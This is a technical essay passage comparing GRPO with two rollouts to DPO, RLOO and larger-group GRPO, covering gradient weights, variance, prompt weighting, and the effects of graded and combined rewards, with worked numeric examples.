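
DPO lowers the logit of the answer 2/3 twice as much as the logit of 4/3, although the policy still produces 4/3 twice as often as 2/3. Both updates raise the pass rate, but only the two-rollout GRPO update follows the gradient of the pass rate.

2-GRPO can do without a fading weight, even though Rafailov and colleagues found the weight important. They tried a baseline that maximised the log-probability of the preferred response and minimised that of the other. Its update on a pair is $s_+-s_-$ with a constant weight, the same as 2-GRPO's up to a factor. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted largely of the word "when" repeated, which Rafailov and colleagues attributed to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood.

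With a fixed dataset, a constant weight keeps lowering the log-probability of the same dispreferred response without limit, even after its probability is negligible. 2-GRPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so it has to sample a wrong answer before it can lower that answer's probability, and the expected effect disappears as the answer becomes rare. The expected update is the gradient of the pass rate, and the pass rate can't exceed 1. Fresh sampling therefore provides some of the limit on updates that the logistic weight provides in offline DPO.

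### Clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO has other ways to limit change. When the trainer reuses a batch, clipping acts on each token separately and cuts its contribution to the policy gradient to zero at a fixed limit. DPO's weight instead applies to a whole pair of responses and shrinks smoothly without reaching zero.

Answer length determines whether clipping or the DPO weight restrains the update more. In the earlier example with one-token answers, clipping at the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 blocks a second GRPO update after a single step of size 1. The log-ratio gap is then only 1, and DPO with β = 0.1 would continue with a weight of 0.475. For two solutions of 200 tokens each, the DPO weight restrains the update more. Clipping stops the update completely only when every token has reached its limit, at a gap of about 81, where the DPO weight would be 0.0003.

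Reusing rollouts also unbalances a GRPO pair, because the probability ratios come to give the right answer's score more weight than the wrong answer's. DPO always gives the two scores equal and opposite weights. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided the issue by running GRPO only on fresh rollouts. They noted that the proof behind PPO's token ratios assumes a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO assigns one to the whole response. DPO doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so they could train it on pairs from a model up to 100 steps old.

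Clipping starts afresh with every batch, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can go in the end. A fixed DPO reference keeps track of the whole distance. The closest counterpart in GRPO is the KL penalty. Differentiating the penalty formula shows that it adds

$$-\kappa\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)$$

to the multiplier of each token's score. With the original κ of 0.04, a token whose probability has doubled since the reference gets a downward push of 0.02, against an upward push of 1 if it belongs to the right answer in a contrast pair. If the pair is a tie, the downward push is all that remains.

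DPO's reference never pulls the policy back in this way. The logistic weight is always positive, so on a contrast pair it can slow the move towards the right answer but not reverse it, and on a tie there is no update. DPO's loss is also unaffected by changes that shift both answers' log-ratios equally. If training leads the model to open every solution with the same new sentence, the log-ratios of the right and wrong answers shift by the same amount and the margin doesn't change. A KL penalty would penalize that change. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes β as a temperature-like setting for how far the policy may move from the reference, which is a reasonable summary for changes that separate right answers from wrong ones but doesn't cover a general drift in style.

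### What "contrastive" covers

Wu and colleagues base the link between GRPO and DPO on a definition, not on a comparison of weights. They call a loss *contrastive* if gradient descent on it moves the parameters along

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-c\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ come from a positive and a negative distribution for the prompt. In the first version of the paper, the coefficients $a$ and $c$ may be any functions of the prompt, the response and the distribution on the other side. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi s$, an update written in scores fits this form once the coefficients absorb a factor of $1/\pi$. For DPO, $a$ and $c$ are $\beta\sigma(-m)$ divided by the probability of the response. For GRPO, they contain the standard deviation of the rewards and, in the original version, the length of the response. Both losses qualify,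 and Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO are fundamentally connected.

The trouble is that a great many other methods qualify as well. Take REINFORCE with any fixed baseline $b$ between 0 and 1. A correct rollout has a multiplier of $1-b$ and an incorrect one $-b$, so the expected update is

$$p(1-b)\,\mu_+-(1-p)\,b\,\mu_- .$$

This has the required form, with a positive coefficient on each side. A trainer who samples one rollout per prompt and subtracts 0.5 from every reward is therefore using a contrastive loss, even though they never compare two answers. The same is true with a learned critic, provided that its predictions stay between 0 and 1. If the coefficients may be zero, even REINFORCE without a baseline is contrastive, although wrong answers contribute nothing to its update.

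All these versions have the same expected update, $\nabla p$, because a fixed baseline doesn't change the average. The baseline changes the estimator, by shifting how much of the update comes from right answers and how much from wrong ones, but it doesn't change the objective. Methods in the class all raise the probability of right answers and lower that of wrong ones, but they may take different steps or have different goals.

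Wu and colleagues first use their definition to ask whether GRPO might also work with a single pair, as DPO does. The definition is adequate for that, but too loose to support the claim in their title that GRPO is "secretly DPO". A better definition would also require the right and wrong answers to have equal total weight, as they do in GRPO and DPO but not with an arbitrary baseline. This would exclude the trainer who subtracts 0.5 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, but would still include GRPO, RLOO and DPO and allow different weights on different pairs.

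### Equality up to positive weights

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove a more precise statement. They study how to train models that use tools to solve a task over several turns, but the theorem also applies to single responses. For binary rewards and unclipped updates on whole responses, they rewrite the difference of two averages in the earlier identity for a mixed group as an average of $s_+-s_-$ over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The DPO update is also a sum of terms $s_+-s_-$, each with the positive weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent "up to positive weighting". In the proof they say that both gradients lie in the same *cone*, meaning the set of all sums of these differences with positive weights.

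This determines the direction of the update for one pair but does not fully determine it for a batch, because different prompts share the same parameters and can pull them in opposite directions. Suppose one prompt's pair would move a parameter by +1 and another's would move it by −0.8. With 2-GRPO's equal weights of 0.5, the sum is +0.1. If the first pair already has a large margin, DPO's weights might be 0.12 and 0.5, and the sum becomes −0.28. The parameter then moves in the opposite direction, even though all the weights are positive. As a result, DPO may make the model worse on the first prompt, where 2-GRPO would have improved it.

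So Truong and colleagues overstate the theorem when they write that DPO preserves GRPO's optimisation direction. They also list avoiding repeated sampling from the current policy as an advantage of DPO. But the theorem compares the two methods on pairs from the same group, and GRPO samples that group from the current policy. With pairs sampled from an older policy, the score differences would change, and the two updates need not even share a cone. In practice, Truong and colleagues sample four fresh rollouts per question and build their preference pairs from those.

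Their results suggest that methods sharing a cone can still perform very differently. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, DPO on whole trajectories reached 61.5%, against 77.2% for Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for tool-using agents. Their full method, which also compares intermediate steps, reached 81.5%. The DPO pairs also favoured solutions with fewer steps and tool calls, so these results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

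### Equal gradients and different optima

Two objectives can have the same gradient at one point but different maxima. 2-GRPO without a KL penalty maximises the expected reward, so on a single prompt any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it uses one correct solution or many. DPO starts from a reward with a KL penalty, for which the optimal policy weights the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. With binary rewards, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and keeps the relative frequencies of the correct solutions the same as in the reference. If the reference has a pass rate of 0.25, the optimal pass rate is about 0.475 for β = 1 and above 0.999 for β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and prevents a collapse onto a few high-reward answers. An exact verifier would remove the first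 reason for the penalty but not the second.

DPO reaches this optimum only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards of 1 and 0, people under that model prefer the wrong answer in 27% of comparisons. Those labels lower the margin while the rest raise it, and the two effects balance when the margin is 1, which for β = 0.1 is a log-ratio gap of 10. A verifier never labels the wrong answer as preferred, so the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling however large $m$ gets. The gap of 20 in the earlier example is already twice the gap at which training on Bradley–Terry labels would settle. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes DPO as implicitly constraining the policy to stay close to the reference. With a verifier's labels, the reference slows the policy's movement away from it but doesn't limit how far the policy goes.

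This brings the two methods closer together in one respect. If the model is able to solve every prompt, both push the pass rates towards 1. They part when the model has to trade one prompt against another. Suppose that there are two prompts, each with one right and one wrong answer, that the reference model solves each half the time, and that β is 1. Then $\sigma(m)$ equals the pass rate, and the DPO loss on a contrast pair is $-\log p$. At the start, the DPO and 2-GRPO updates are identical. Now suppose that the model can reach only two outcomes:

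| Outcome | Pass rates | Mean pass rate | Mean DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 and 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A has the higher expected reward, but B has the lower DPO loss because that loss is large when a pass rate is low and falls only slightly when a high pass rate rises further. The DPO loss gives both prompts equal weight here.

The disagreement remains when DPO draws fresh pairs. In this example, the logistic weight is $1-p$, so the expected online DPO update on a prompt is $2(1-p)\nabla p$. This is the gradient of $1-(1-p)^2$, the probability that at least one of two rollouts is correct. That probability averages 0.72 for A and 0.84 for B, so online DPO with a fixed reference also favours B. If the trainer updates the reference at every step, the expected update is $\nabla p$ throughout, and DPO favours A, as 2-GRPO does. A smaller β weakens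 the effect of a fixed reference but doesn't remove it.

Lanchantin and colleagues make the related point that no theory guarantees how much a fall in the DPO loss will raise the expected reward. In their online DPO runs on mathematics, response lengths collapsed when they left the reference unsynchronised, which suggests that the choice of reference also matters in practice.

2-GRPO and fixed-reference DPO agree on the first step but can have different optima. Methods can also share an optimum without necessarily taking the same steps. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) compares online DPO with a procedure that fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and then computes the best KL-regularised policy for it. The two have the same loss on every history of comparisons, so solving both exactly gives the same policy, but the paper explicitly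 does not claim that approximate training would take the same steps.

The table below compares 2-GRPO with online DPO on two fresh rollouts per prompt. It leaves out GRPO's KL penalty except where stated.

| | 2-GRPO | Online DPO | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction on one contrast pair, without length averaging | $s_+-s_-$ | $s_+-s_-$ | Identical |
| Update on a tie | None | None | Identical |
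| Weight when policy and reference are the same | 1/2 | β/2 | Equal up to β |
| Expected update with a reference reset at every step | $\nabla p$ | $\beta\nabla p$ | Equal up to β |
| Weight on a fresh pair with a fixed reference | 1/2 | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | Differs once the policy moves |
| Repeated updates on one pair | Token ratios with a hard limit | Smoothly changing weight for the whole pair | Differs |
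| Role of a fixed reference | Optional KL penalty, which also acts on ties | Changes the weight of contrast pairs only | Differs |
| Treatment of length | Original version averages over tokens | Adds up the tokens | Differs, except from Dr. GRPO |
| Trade-offs between prompts with a fixed reference | Highest mean pass rate | Depends on margins from the reference | Can differ |

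## What a larger group changes in theory

Two rollouts are enough for the update to follow the gradient of the pass rate on average, so the case for a larger group must rest on something else. With more rollouts per prompt, GRPO can compare each answer with several others, and the answers are less likely to all get the same reward, which would produce no update. Both make better use of the answers the model generates. But in groups of four or more, dividing by the standard deviation gives easy and hard prompts extra weight, which changes the goal of training.

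### Every pair in the group

RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the others. This is the same as comparing it with each of the others in turn and averaging the results:

$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j).$$

Multiplying by the score $s_i$ and averaging over the group gives a sum in which every two rollouts meet twice, once as $(r_i-r_j)s_i$ and once as $(r_j-r_i)s_j$. These add up to $(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$, so

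$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^{\text{RLOO}}s_i=\binom G2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

Each pair's term is the 2-GRPO update, $\tfrac12(s_+-s_-)$ for a contrast pair and zero for a tie. RLOO on a group of 16 is therefore the average of 2-GRPO over all 120 pairs in the group. Dr. GRPO is the same average multiplied by 15/16. Splitting the 16 rollouts into separate pairs uses only eight of the 120.

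Suppose four rollouts on the fractions problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the trainer splits them into two pairs, one pair contrasts the right answer with a wrong one, and the other pair ties and contributes nothing. Averaging over all six possible pairs gives an update with the same coefficient, 1/4, but it contrasts the right answer with the mean of all three wrong ones. This update is also the average of the updates from every possible split. Averaging equally likely versions of an estimate keeps its mean and can't increase its variance, so on a single prompt the whole group is at least as good as separate pairs.

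Standard GRPO only multiplies this average by a number that depends on how many rollouts are correct, so *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) describes it as contrastive optimisation over all pairs of right and wrong answers.

A group provides less information than its number of pairs suggests. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts $k(G-k)$ contrast pairs in a group of $G$ rollouts, $k$ of them correct. A group of eight therefore has 16 pairs if four rollouts are correct and 7 if only one is. But those seven pairs all contain the same correct rollout, so anything peculiar to it affects all seven and doesn't average out.

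### Noise at a fixed number of rollouts

Statisticians call an average of one function over all pairs in a sample a *U-statistic*. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the theory of U-statistics, which goes back to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding, to split the noise in the update into three parts. Suppose the trainer samples $B$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The mean squared distance between the update and the true gradient is then

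$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)} .$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the gradient of the pass rate varies from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain if the baseline were the true pass rate, and $c_3$ is the extra noise from using the other rollouts as the baseline. (Zhou and colleagues write $G^2$ in the last denominator, which makes little difference in large groups. The exact factor is $G(G-1)$, and in a group of two it matters.)

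With a fixed budget of $N=BG$ rollouts, the error becomes

$$\frac1N\left(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\right).$$

On a fixed budget, a larger group means fewer prompts, which raises the $c_1$ term, but it also gives each rollout a better baseline, which lowers the $c_3$ term. Regardless of the budget, the best size is about $1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, or $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$ in Zhou and colleagues' version. Two rollouts are best if $c_3$ is less than twice $c_1$.

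The three-answer policy for the fractions problem, with a pass rate of 0.25, shows the trade-off between larger groups and more problems. If the trainer uses 16 rollouts on this one problem, the squared error of the gradient estimate is 0.0066 for a single group and 0.0166 for eight separate pairs. With the true pass rate as the baseline, it would be 0.0059. If there are many such problems and their gradients point in unrelated directions, one problem's gradient is a poor estimate of the average, however precisely the trainer measures it. A group of 16 on one problem then has an error of 0.061 as an estimate of the average gradient, while pairs on eight different problems have an error of 0.023.

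A poor baseline also adds only a limited amount of variance. If right and wrong answers have scores of similar size, and the gradient is small compared with the noise, then $c_2$ and $c_3$ are nearly equal. Pairs then have at most about twice the variance that the same number of rollouts would have with a perfect baseline, while groups of 16 have about 7% more. Sampling more prompts can offset some or all of the increase for pairs.

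Zhou and colleagues measured the error on 500 arithmetic questions, using three versions of a language model with half a billion parameters. With groups of eight, the error was close to the error with the true pass rate as the baseline, and at 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable. The smallest group they tried was four. In their training runs, groups of 32 or more did better than smaller ones, but mostly by margins too small to be statistically significant.

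Their formula for the best group size is at most a guide, because it minimises an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The constants also change as the model learns. In a large model, the scores of long answers may point in so many unrelated directions that $c_3$ is far larger than $c_1$. The best group size would then be much larger than in the three-answer example.

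### How much each prompt counts

The theory of noise assumes that groups of all sizes estimate the same gradient. This is true of RLOO and Dr. GRPO, up to a constant, but not of GRPO with its division by the standard deviation. In a mixed group, the GRPO update is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers. On average that difference is $\mu_+-\mu_-$, which equals $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. The expected update is therefore

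$$w_G(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad w_G(p)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)} .$$

The factor $w_G(p)$ is the *prompt weight*, which determines how much a small gain in the pass rate on this prompt counts in training. With two rollouts, the weight is 1 at every pass rate. With three, it is also constant, at $\sqrt2$, because a group of three has the same standard deviation with one correct rollout as with two. With four or more, the weight is larger for very easy and very hard prompts than for those in between.

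As the group grows, $k/G$ approaches $p$ and the weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so GRPO with very large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show more generally that training maximises an increasing function of the pass rate, and that the choice of advantage determines which function. For plain REINFORCE the function is the pass rate itself, and for GRPO it is close to $\arcsin\sqrt p$. With finite groups GRPO only approximates the arcsine objective, because its weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, while the arcsine weight grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

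A DPO-style trainer may instead keep sampling until it has one right and one wrong answer. Each prompt then contributes exactly one contrast pair, and the expected update, $\tfrac12(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, is half the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the trainer stops after $N$ rollouts and then draws one right and one wrong answer at random, a pair is available with probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$, so the weight is proportional to

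$$\frac{1-p^N-(1-p)^N}{p(1-p)} .$$

For $N=2$ this weight is constant, as in 2-GRPO, and for large $N$ it approaches the log-odds weight. For DPO, both results assume that the trainer resets the reference at every step. With a fixed reference, the logistic weight changes the balance again.

The learning rate can absorb a constant factor, so in the table below only the comparison within each row matters.

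| Method | Weight at p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 | Ratio of p = 0.05 to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-GRPO: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 1.93 | 2.85 | 3.27 | 1.7 |
| GRPO, very large group: $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 2 | 3.33 | 4.59 | 2.3 |
| One contrast pair from a pool of 16 | 4 | 9.05 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| One contrast pair, always found: $1/(p(1-p))$ | 4 | 11.1 | 21.1 | 5.3 |

For 2-GRPO, raising one prompt's pass rate from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. With very large groups, the gain from 5% to 10% counts 1.9 times as much as the other, and for the trainer who always finds a pair, 3.7 times as much. In all three cases, going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 5% to 10%. Like DPO's logistic weight, these prompt weights affect the final result only if the model has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, or if training stops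 early.

Bay and Yearick, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate how much this matters on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They treat each problem as having its own single parameter. Without division by the standard deviation, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 supply 13.9% of the total gradient. Dividing by it raises their share to 24.7% in very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

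In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, which weights prompts as 2-GRPO does. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes every step at least twice as large, so part of this gap may reflect faster training overall. The simulated prompts share no parameters, so they cannot conflict with one another.

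Bay and Yearick also derive a *group-size law*, which gives the number of rollouts GRPO needs for its expected update to come close to its large-group limit, the arcsine gradient. To reach a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of that limit, it needs roughly $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ rollouts, where $p$ is the pass rate. The exact requirement for 95% is 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, 36 at 0.1 and 69 at 0.05. Two rollouts reach only 30% of the limit at a pass rate of 0.1. However, the expected 2-GRPO update is exactly the gradient of the pass rate, so the law is an argument for large groups only if the trainer wants the arcsine weighting.

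### Silent groups

A group is silent with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G .$$

The two rollouts in a pair get the same reward with probability at least one half, whatever the pass rate. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that all rewards would be the same in 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. In this calculation, about 11% of the problems would give identical rewards at any group size, because the model solved them in all or none of 64 attempts.

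Small groups look less wasteful than these figures suggest when both methods get the same number of rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.1, a single pair gives no training signal 82% of the time, and a group of 16 gives none 19% of the time. But eight separate pairs use as many rollouts as the group of 16, and the chance that none of the eight gives a signal is $0.82^8$, or about 20%. The chance of at least one contrast between a right and a wrong answer is therefore about 81% for the group and 80% for the pairs. At a pass rate of 0.01, both are about 15%. On a hard prompt, the difficulty is getting any right answer, and when a pair contains one, the other answer is almost certainly wrong.

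A larger group helps mostly by making better use of a correct answer. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, a group of 16 contrasts it with the other 15, while eight pairs contrast it with one wrong answer and leave the other 14 rollouts in ties.

The treatment of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong can also change the prompt weights. DAPO replaces these groups with groups from other prompts, which only rescales the objective, according to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026). Resampling the *same* prompt until a pair has one right and one wrong answer changes the objective to the log-odds objective.

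Trainers can also vary the number of rollouts from prompt to prompt. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first sample a few rollouts on each prompt, then use the rest of the budget on prompts whose pass rate in that sample is between 0.125 and 0.75, because they argue that the GRPO gradient is largest when right and wrong answers are equally common. In tests on mathematics problems with 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, ordinary GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. The savings were smaller with 16 rollouts per prompt, where ordinary GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many.

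Kim and colleagues say that their method leaves the training objective unchanged. This seems to conflict with *Prompts Live on an Arc*, which shows that every rule for choosing prompts implies its own objective. Skipping a prompt sets its weight to zero for that step, so the method gains efficiency but also changes what the model trains on.

### The case for two rollouts

Wu and colleagues give several theoretical arguments that small groups are enough. One is that contrasting right and wrong answers reduces noise through a *control variate*, a random quantity subtracted from another because the two tend to err in the same direction. In their proposition, subtracting a multiple of the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score lowers the variance if the two scores have a positive covariance and the multiple isn't too large. They expect the scores to be correlated because the same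 model produces both answers from the same prompt.

For a fixed prompt and policy, however, the rollouts are independent draws. Their scores remain independent given that one is right and the other wrong, so the covariance is zero and subtracting one score from the other adds variance. Across prompts, the covariance tends to be negative. On each prompt the score averages to zero over all responses, so the mean scores of right and wrong answers point in opposite directions.

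Using a group's mean reward as a baseline can reduce noise, but in a pair it often doesn't. If right and wrong answers have scores of similar size and the gradient is small compared with the noise, RLOO has lower variance than REINFORCE without a baseline only when the pass rate is above about $1/G$, which is 1/2 for a pair and 1/16 for a group of 16. On the fractions problem, where the pass rate is 0.25, the variance of a two-rollout update is 0.133 with the pair's baseline and 0.082 without a baseline. Zhou and colleagues found that the group baseline always reduced the error, but this doesn't contradict the result for pairs because the smallest groups they measured had four rollouts.

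Wu and colleagues also rely on their result that the advantages in 2-GRPO match those of a perfect critic on average. This doesn't show that 2-GRPO approximates 16-GRPO, because in their calculation the average advantage in a very large group has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the arcsine weight. They call this factor a design choice and say its value remains an open question.

One proposed remedy for the noise in small groups is to put more prompts into each batch. The supporting lemma says that the variance of an average over independent items falls as the number of items grows, and it is applied with each rollout counted as an item. But rollouts in the same group share a prompt and affect one another's advantages, so they aren't independent. The lemma also gives the same result for 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each as for 256 prompts with two, because both make 512 rollouts. By the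 formula from the U-statistic analysis, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, moving from 16 rollouts to two with the total fixed at 512 divides the noise from the choice of prompts by eight and multiplies the extra noise from the baseline by 15. More prompts may therefore be a good remedy, but only if they remove more noise than the poorer baseline adds.

Their last argument is that, on hard prompts, several visits with two rollouts each are at least as likely to find a right answer as one visit with the same total number of rollouts, provided that the pass rate never falls below its initial value. A contrast also requires a wrong answer in the same group, but the conclusion still holds if the model improves a little between visits. At a constant pass rate of 0.1, eight pairs are slightly less likely to contain a contrast than one group of 16. If the pass rate rises to 0.12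 after the fourth pair, their chance is 82.5%, slightly better than the group's. But training on other prompts can also lower the pass rate, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

The condition of equal rollouts doesn't hold in their main experiments. Both methods trained for ten passes over the data, so 2-GRPO sampled each prompt 20 times and 16-GRPO sampled it 160 times. For a prompt whose pass rate stays at 0.01, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 18% with 20 rollouts and 80% with 160. So the proposition can't explain why 2-GRPO would do well on very hard prompts in those runs.

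Wu and colleagues describe the estimate as *unbiased* regardless of group size, which is true of the contrast but not of the whole GRPO update. In a mixed group of any size, the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers has expected value $\mu_+-\mu_-$, but the expected value of the update's coefficient changes with group size. On a single prompt, without length averaging, 2-GRPO gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the pass rate, while 16-GRPO is biased for both that gradient and the arcsine gradient. At a pass rate of 0.1, the expected 16-GRPO update is 2.85 times the pass-rate gradient and 85% of the arcsine gradient.

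### Are group-relative advantages biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* uses "biased" in a different sense, so it does not contradict the argument above. It defines the true advantage as the reward minus the true pass rate, $r-p$, and the estimated advantage as the reward minus the group mean. The bias is the average of the estimated advantage minus the true one, taken only over groups that are not silent. It is negative for prompts with a pass rate below one half and positive for those above.

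By this definition, pairs are more biased than larger groups. The mean reward of a contrast pair is always 1/2, so at a pass rate of 0.1 both advantages are 0.4 too low. For a group of 16, the average error is only 0.023. But the paper also notes that the error averages to zero over all groups, including silent ones. For pairs at the same pass rate, the errors cancel exactly because 18% are contrast pairs with advantages 0.4 too low, 81% are entirely wrong with advantages 0.1 too high, and 1% are entirely right with advantages 0.9 too low.

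The paper also finds that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit in mixed groups. If a tenth of all rollouts on a prompt are right, a right answer's advantage before division is 0.5 in a contrast pair instead of 0.9. However, right answers make up half of the rollouts in contrast pairs. This larger share offsets the smaller advantage, so the expected update is still proportional to the gradient of the pass rate.

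After division by the standard deviation, the right answer's advantage is 1, which is more than the 0.9 needed to match the gradient of the pass rate but less than the 3 needed to match the arcsine gradient. Whether hard prompts get too little credit therefore depends on which objective the trainer wants to maximize.

So the paper is consistent with the result that updates from two rollouts follow the gradient of the pass rate on average. Its method tracks the difficulty of prompts over time and amplifies the updates from hard ones, which amounts to weighting prompts differently. The paper reports higher accuracy with this method on five mathematics benchmarks, which is a reason to consider giving hard prompts more weight. A trainer can do that with any group size by multiplying each prompt's update by a factor.

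## Graded, combined and mistaken rewards

The results so far assume that every reward is 1 or 0 and that the verifier is always right. With more than two reward values, 2-GRPO is still a preference method but no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. If the verifier makes mistakes, 2-GRPO follows the gradient of the measured pass rate, which can differ from the true pass rate.

### Graded rewards

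Suppose a program's reward is the share of tests it passes, and two sampled programs score 0.51 and 0.50. The standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. Vojnovic and Yun showed that, with two samples, these advantages depend only on the sign of the reward difference. Two-sample RLOO uses the difference itself, so it would give 0.01 and −0.01. The two methods agree on right-or-wrong rewards only because the difference is then always 1, 0 or −1, and each of these numbers equals its sign.

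Ignoring the size of the reward difference can change which answers training favours. Suppose the policy writes three programs, with the scores and probabilities below. The mean reward is 0.55, so the program that scores 0.51 is slightly below average. But in a pair it scores higher than its partner 45% of the time and lower only 10% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.35.

| Score | Probability | Logit change along the gradient of the mean reward | Expected logit change with 2-GRPO |
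|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +0.045 | +0.090 |
| 0.51 | 0.45 | −0.020 | +0.158 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.025 | −0.248 |

2-GRPO raises the mediocre program's logit more than the perfect program's. Online DPO does the same if the trainer labels the higher-scoring program as preferred and resets the reference model at every step. So with graded rewards, 2-GRPO still corresponds to DPO but no longer to RLOO.

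A larger group keeps more of the information. If two of eight programs score 1, two score 0.51, two score 0.50 and two score 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0.02, −0.01 and −1.42, so the gap between 1 and 0 still counts 100 times as much as the gap between 0.51 and 0.50. But this works only within a group. If seven programs score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a program that scores 1 when the other seven score 0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a recommender trained with groups of eight, where an item that one of 40 people had named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 had named. One run diverged after about 850 steps, but another, which also controlled for length, trained normally.

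Without the division, the two programs in a pair have advantages of ±0.005, compared with ±0.5 for scores of 1 and 0, and the average update is again proportional to the gradient of the mean reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested this change on a model that forecasts events, with rewards designed to favour honest probabilities. Dropping the division made the probabilities more accurate but did not significantly change the share of correct top predictions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it helped with a learned reward model but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

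Some training methods use the ranking of rewards and discard their size. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) give the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly between them by rank. They argue that reward models are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. With two responses, the advantages are ±2, twice those in GRPO, so 2-GRPO is already a rank-based method.

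The two methods differ only in larger groups, and Choi and colleagues used eight rollouts throughout. After the same number of training steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-5 as judge preferred GOPO's summaries of Reddit posts to GRPO's in 52–61% of comparisons, and its chat responses in 46–59%. By their analysis, GOPO's updates have about 1.7 times the variance of GRPO's at this group size and move the policy away from its starting point faster, so part of GOPO's lead may come from larger updates.

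### Combined rewards

Trainers often add a small bonus for following a format. On the fractions problem, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and putting the final answer in a box earns another 0.1. Two rollouts end in the wrong answer, 4/3, but only one boxes it. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and their advantages are 1 and −1. The boxed wrong answer gets the same advantage as a right answer paired with a wrong one.

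If one rollout is right and the other wrong, the right one gets the higher reward whatever its format. The bonus therefore only breaks ties. Any bonus between 0 and 1 has the same effect, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 would change nothing.

Ties in correctness are common, so the tie-breaker matters a great deal. Let $q$ be the probability that a rollout boxes its answer, and suppose that this is independent of whether the answer is right. The expected 2-GRPO update is then

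$$\nabla p+\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]\nabla q,$$

where the trainer intended $\nabla p+0.1\,\nabla q$. The factor in brackets is the probability of a tie in correctness. The next table shows how much format counts relative to correctness when half of the rollouts are boxed. The figures for groups of 16 are approximate.

| Pass rate | Intended | Groups of 16 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
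| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A larger group usually contains both right and wrong answers, which keeps the bonus small relative to the reward for correctness. On very hard prompts, most groups of 16 are entirely wrong too, so the larger group helps much less.

The drift towards format slows by itself once nearly every answer is boxed, because pairs then rarely differ in format. A bonus is more dangerous if it conflicts with correctness or if responses keep differing in how much of it they get.

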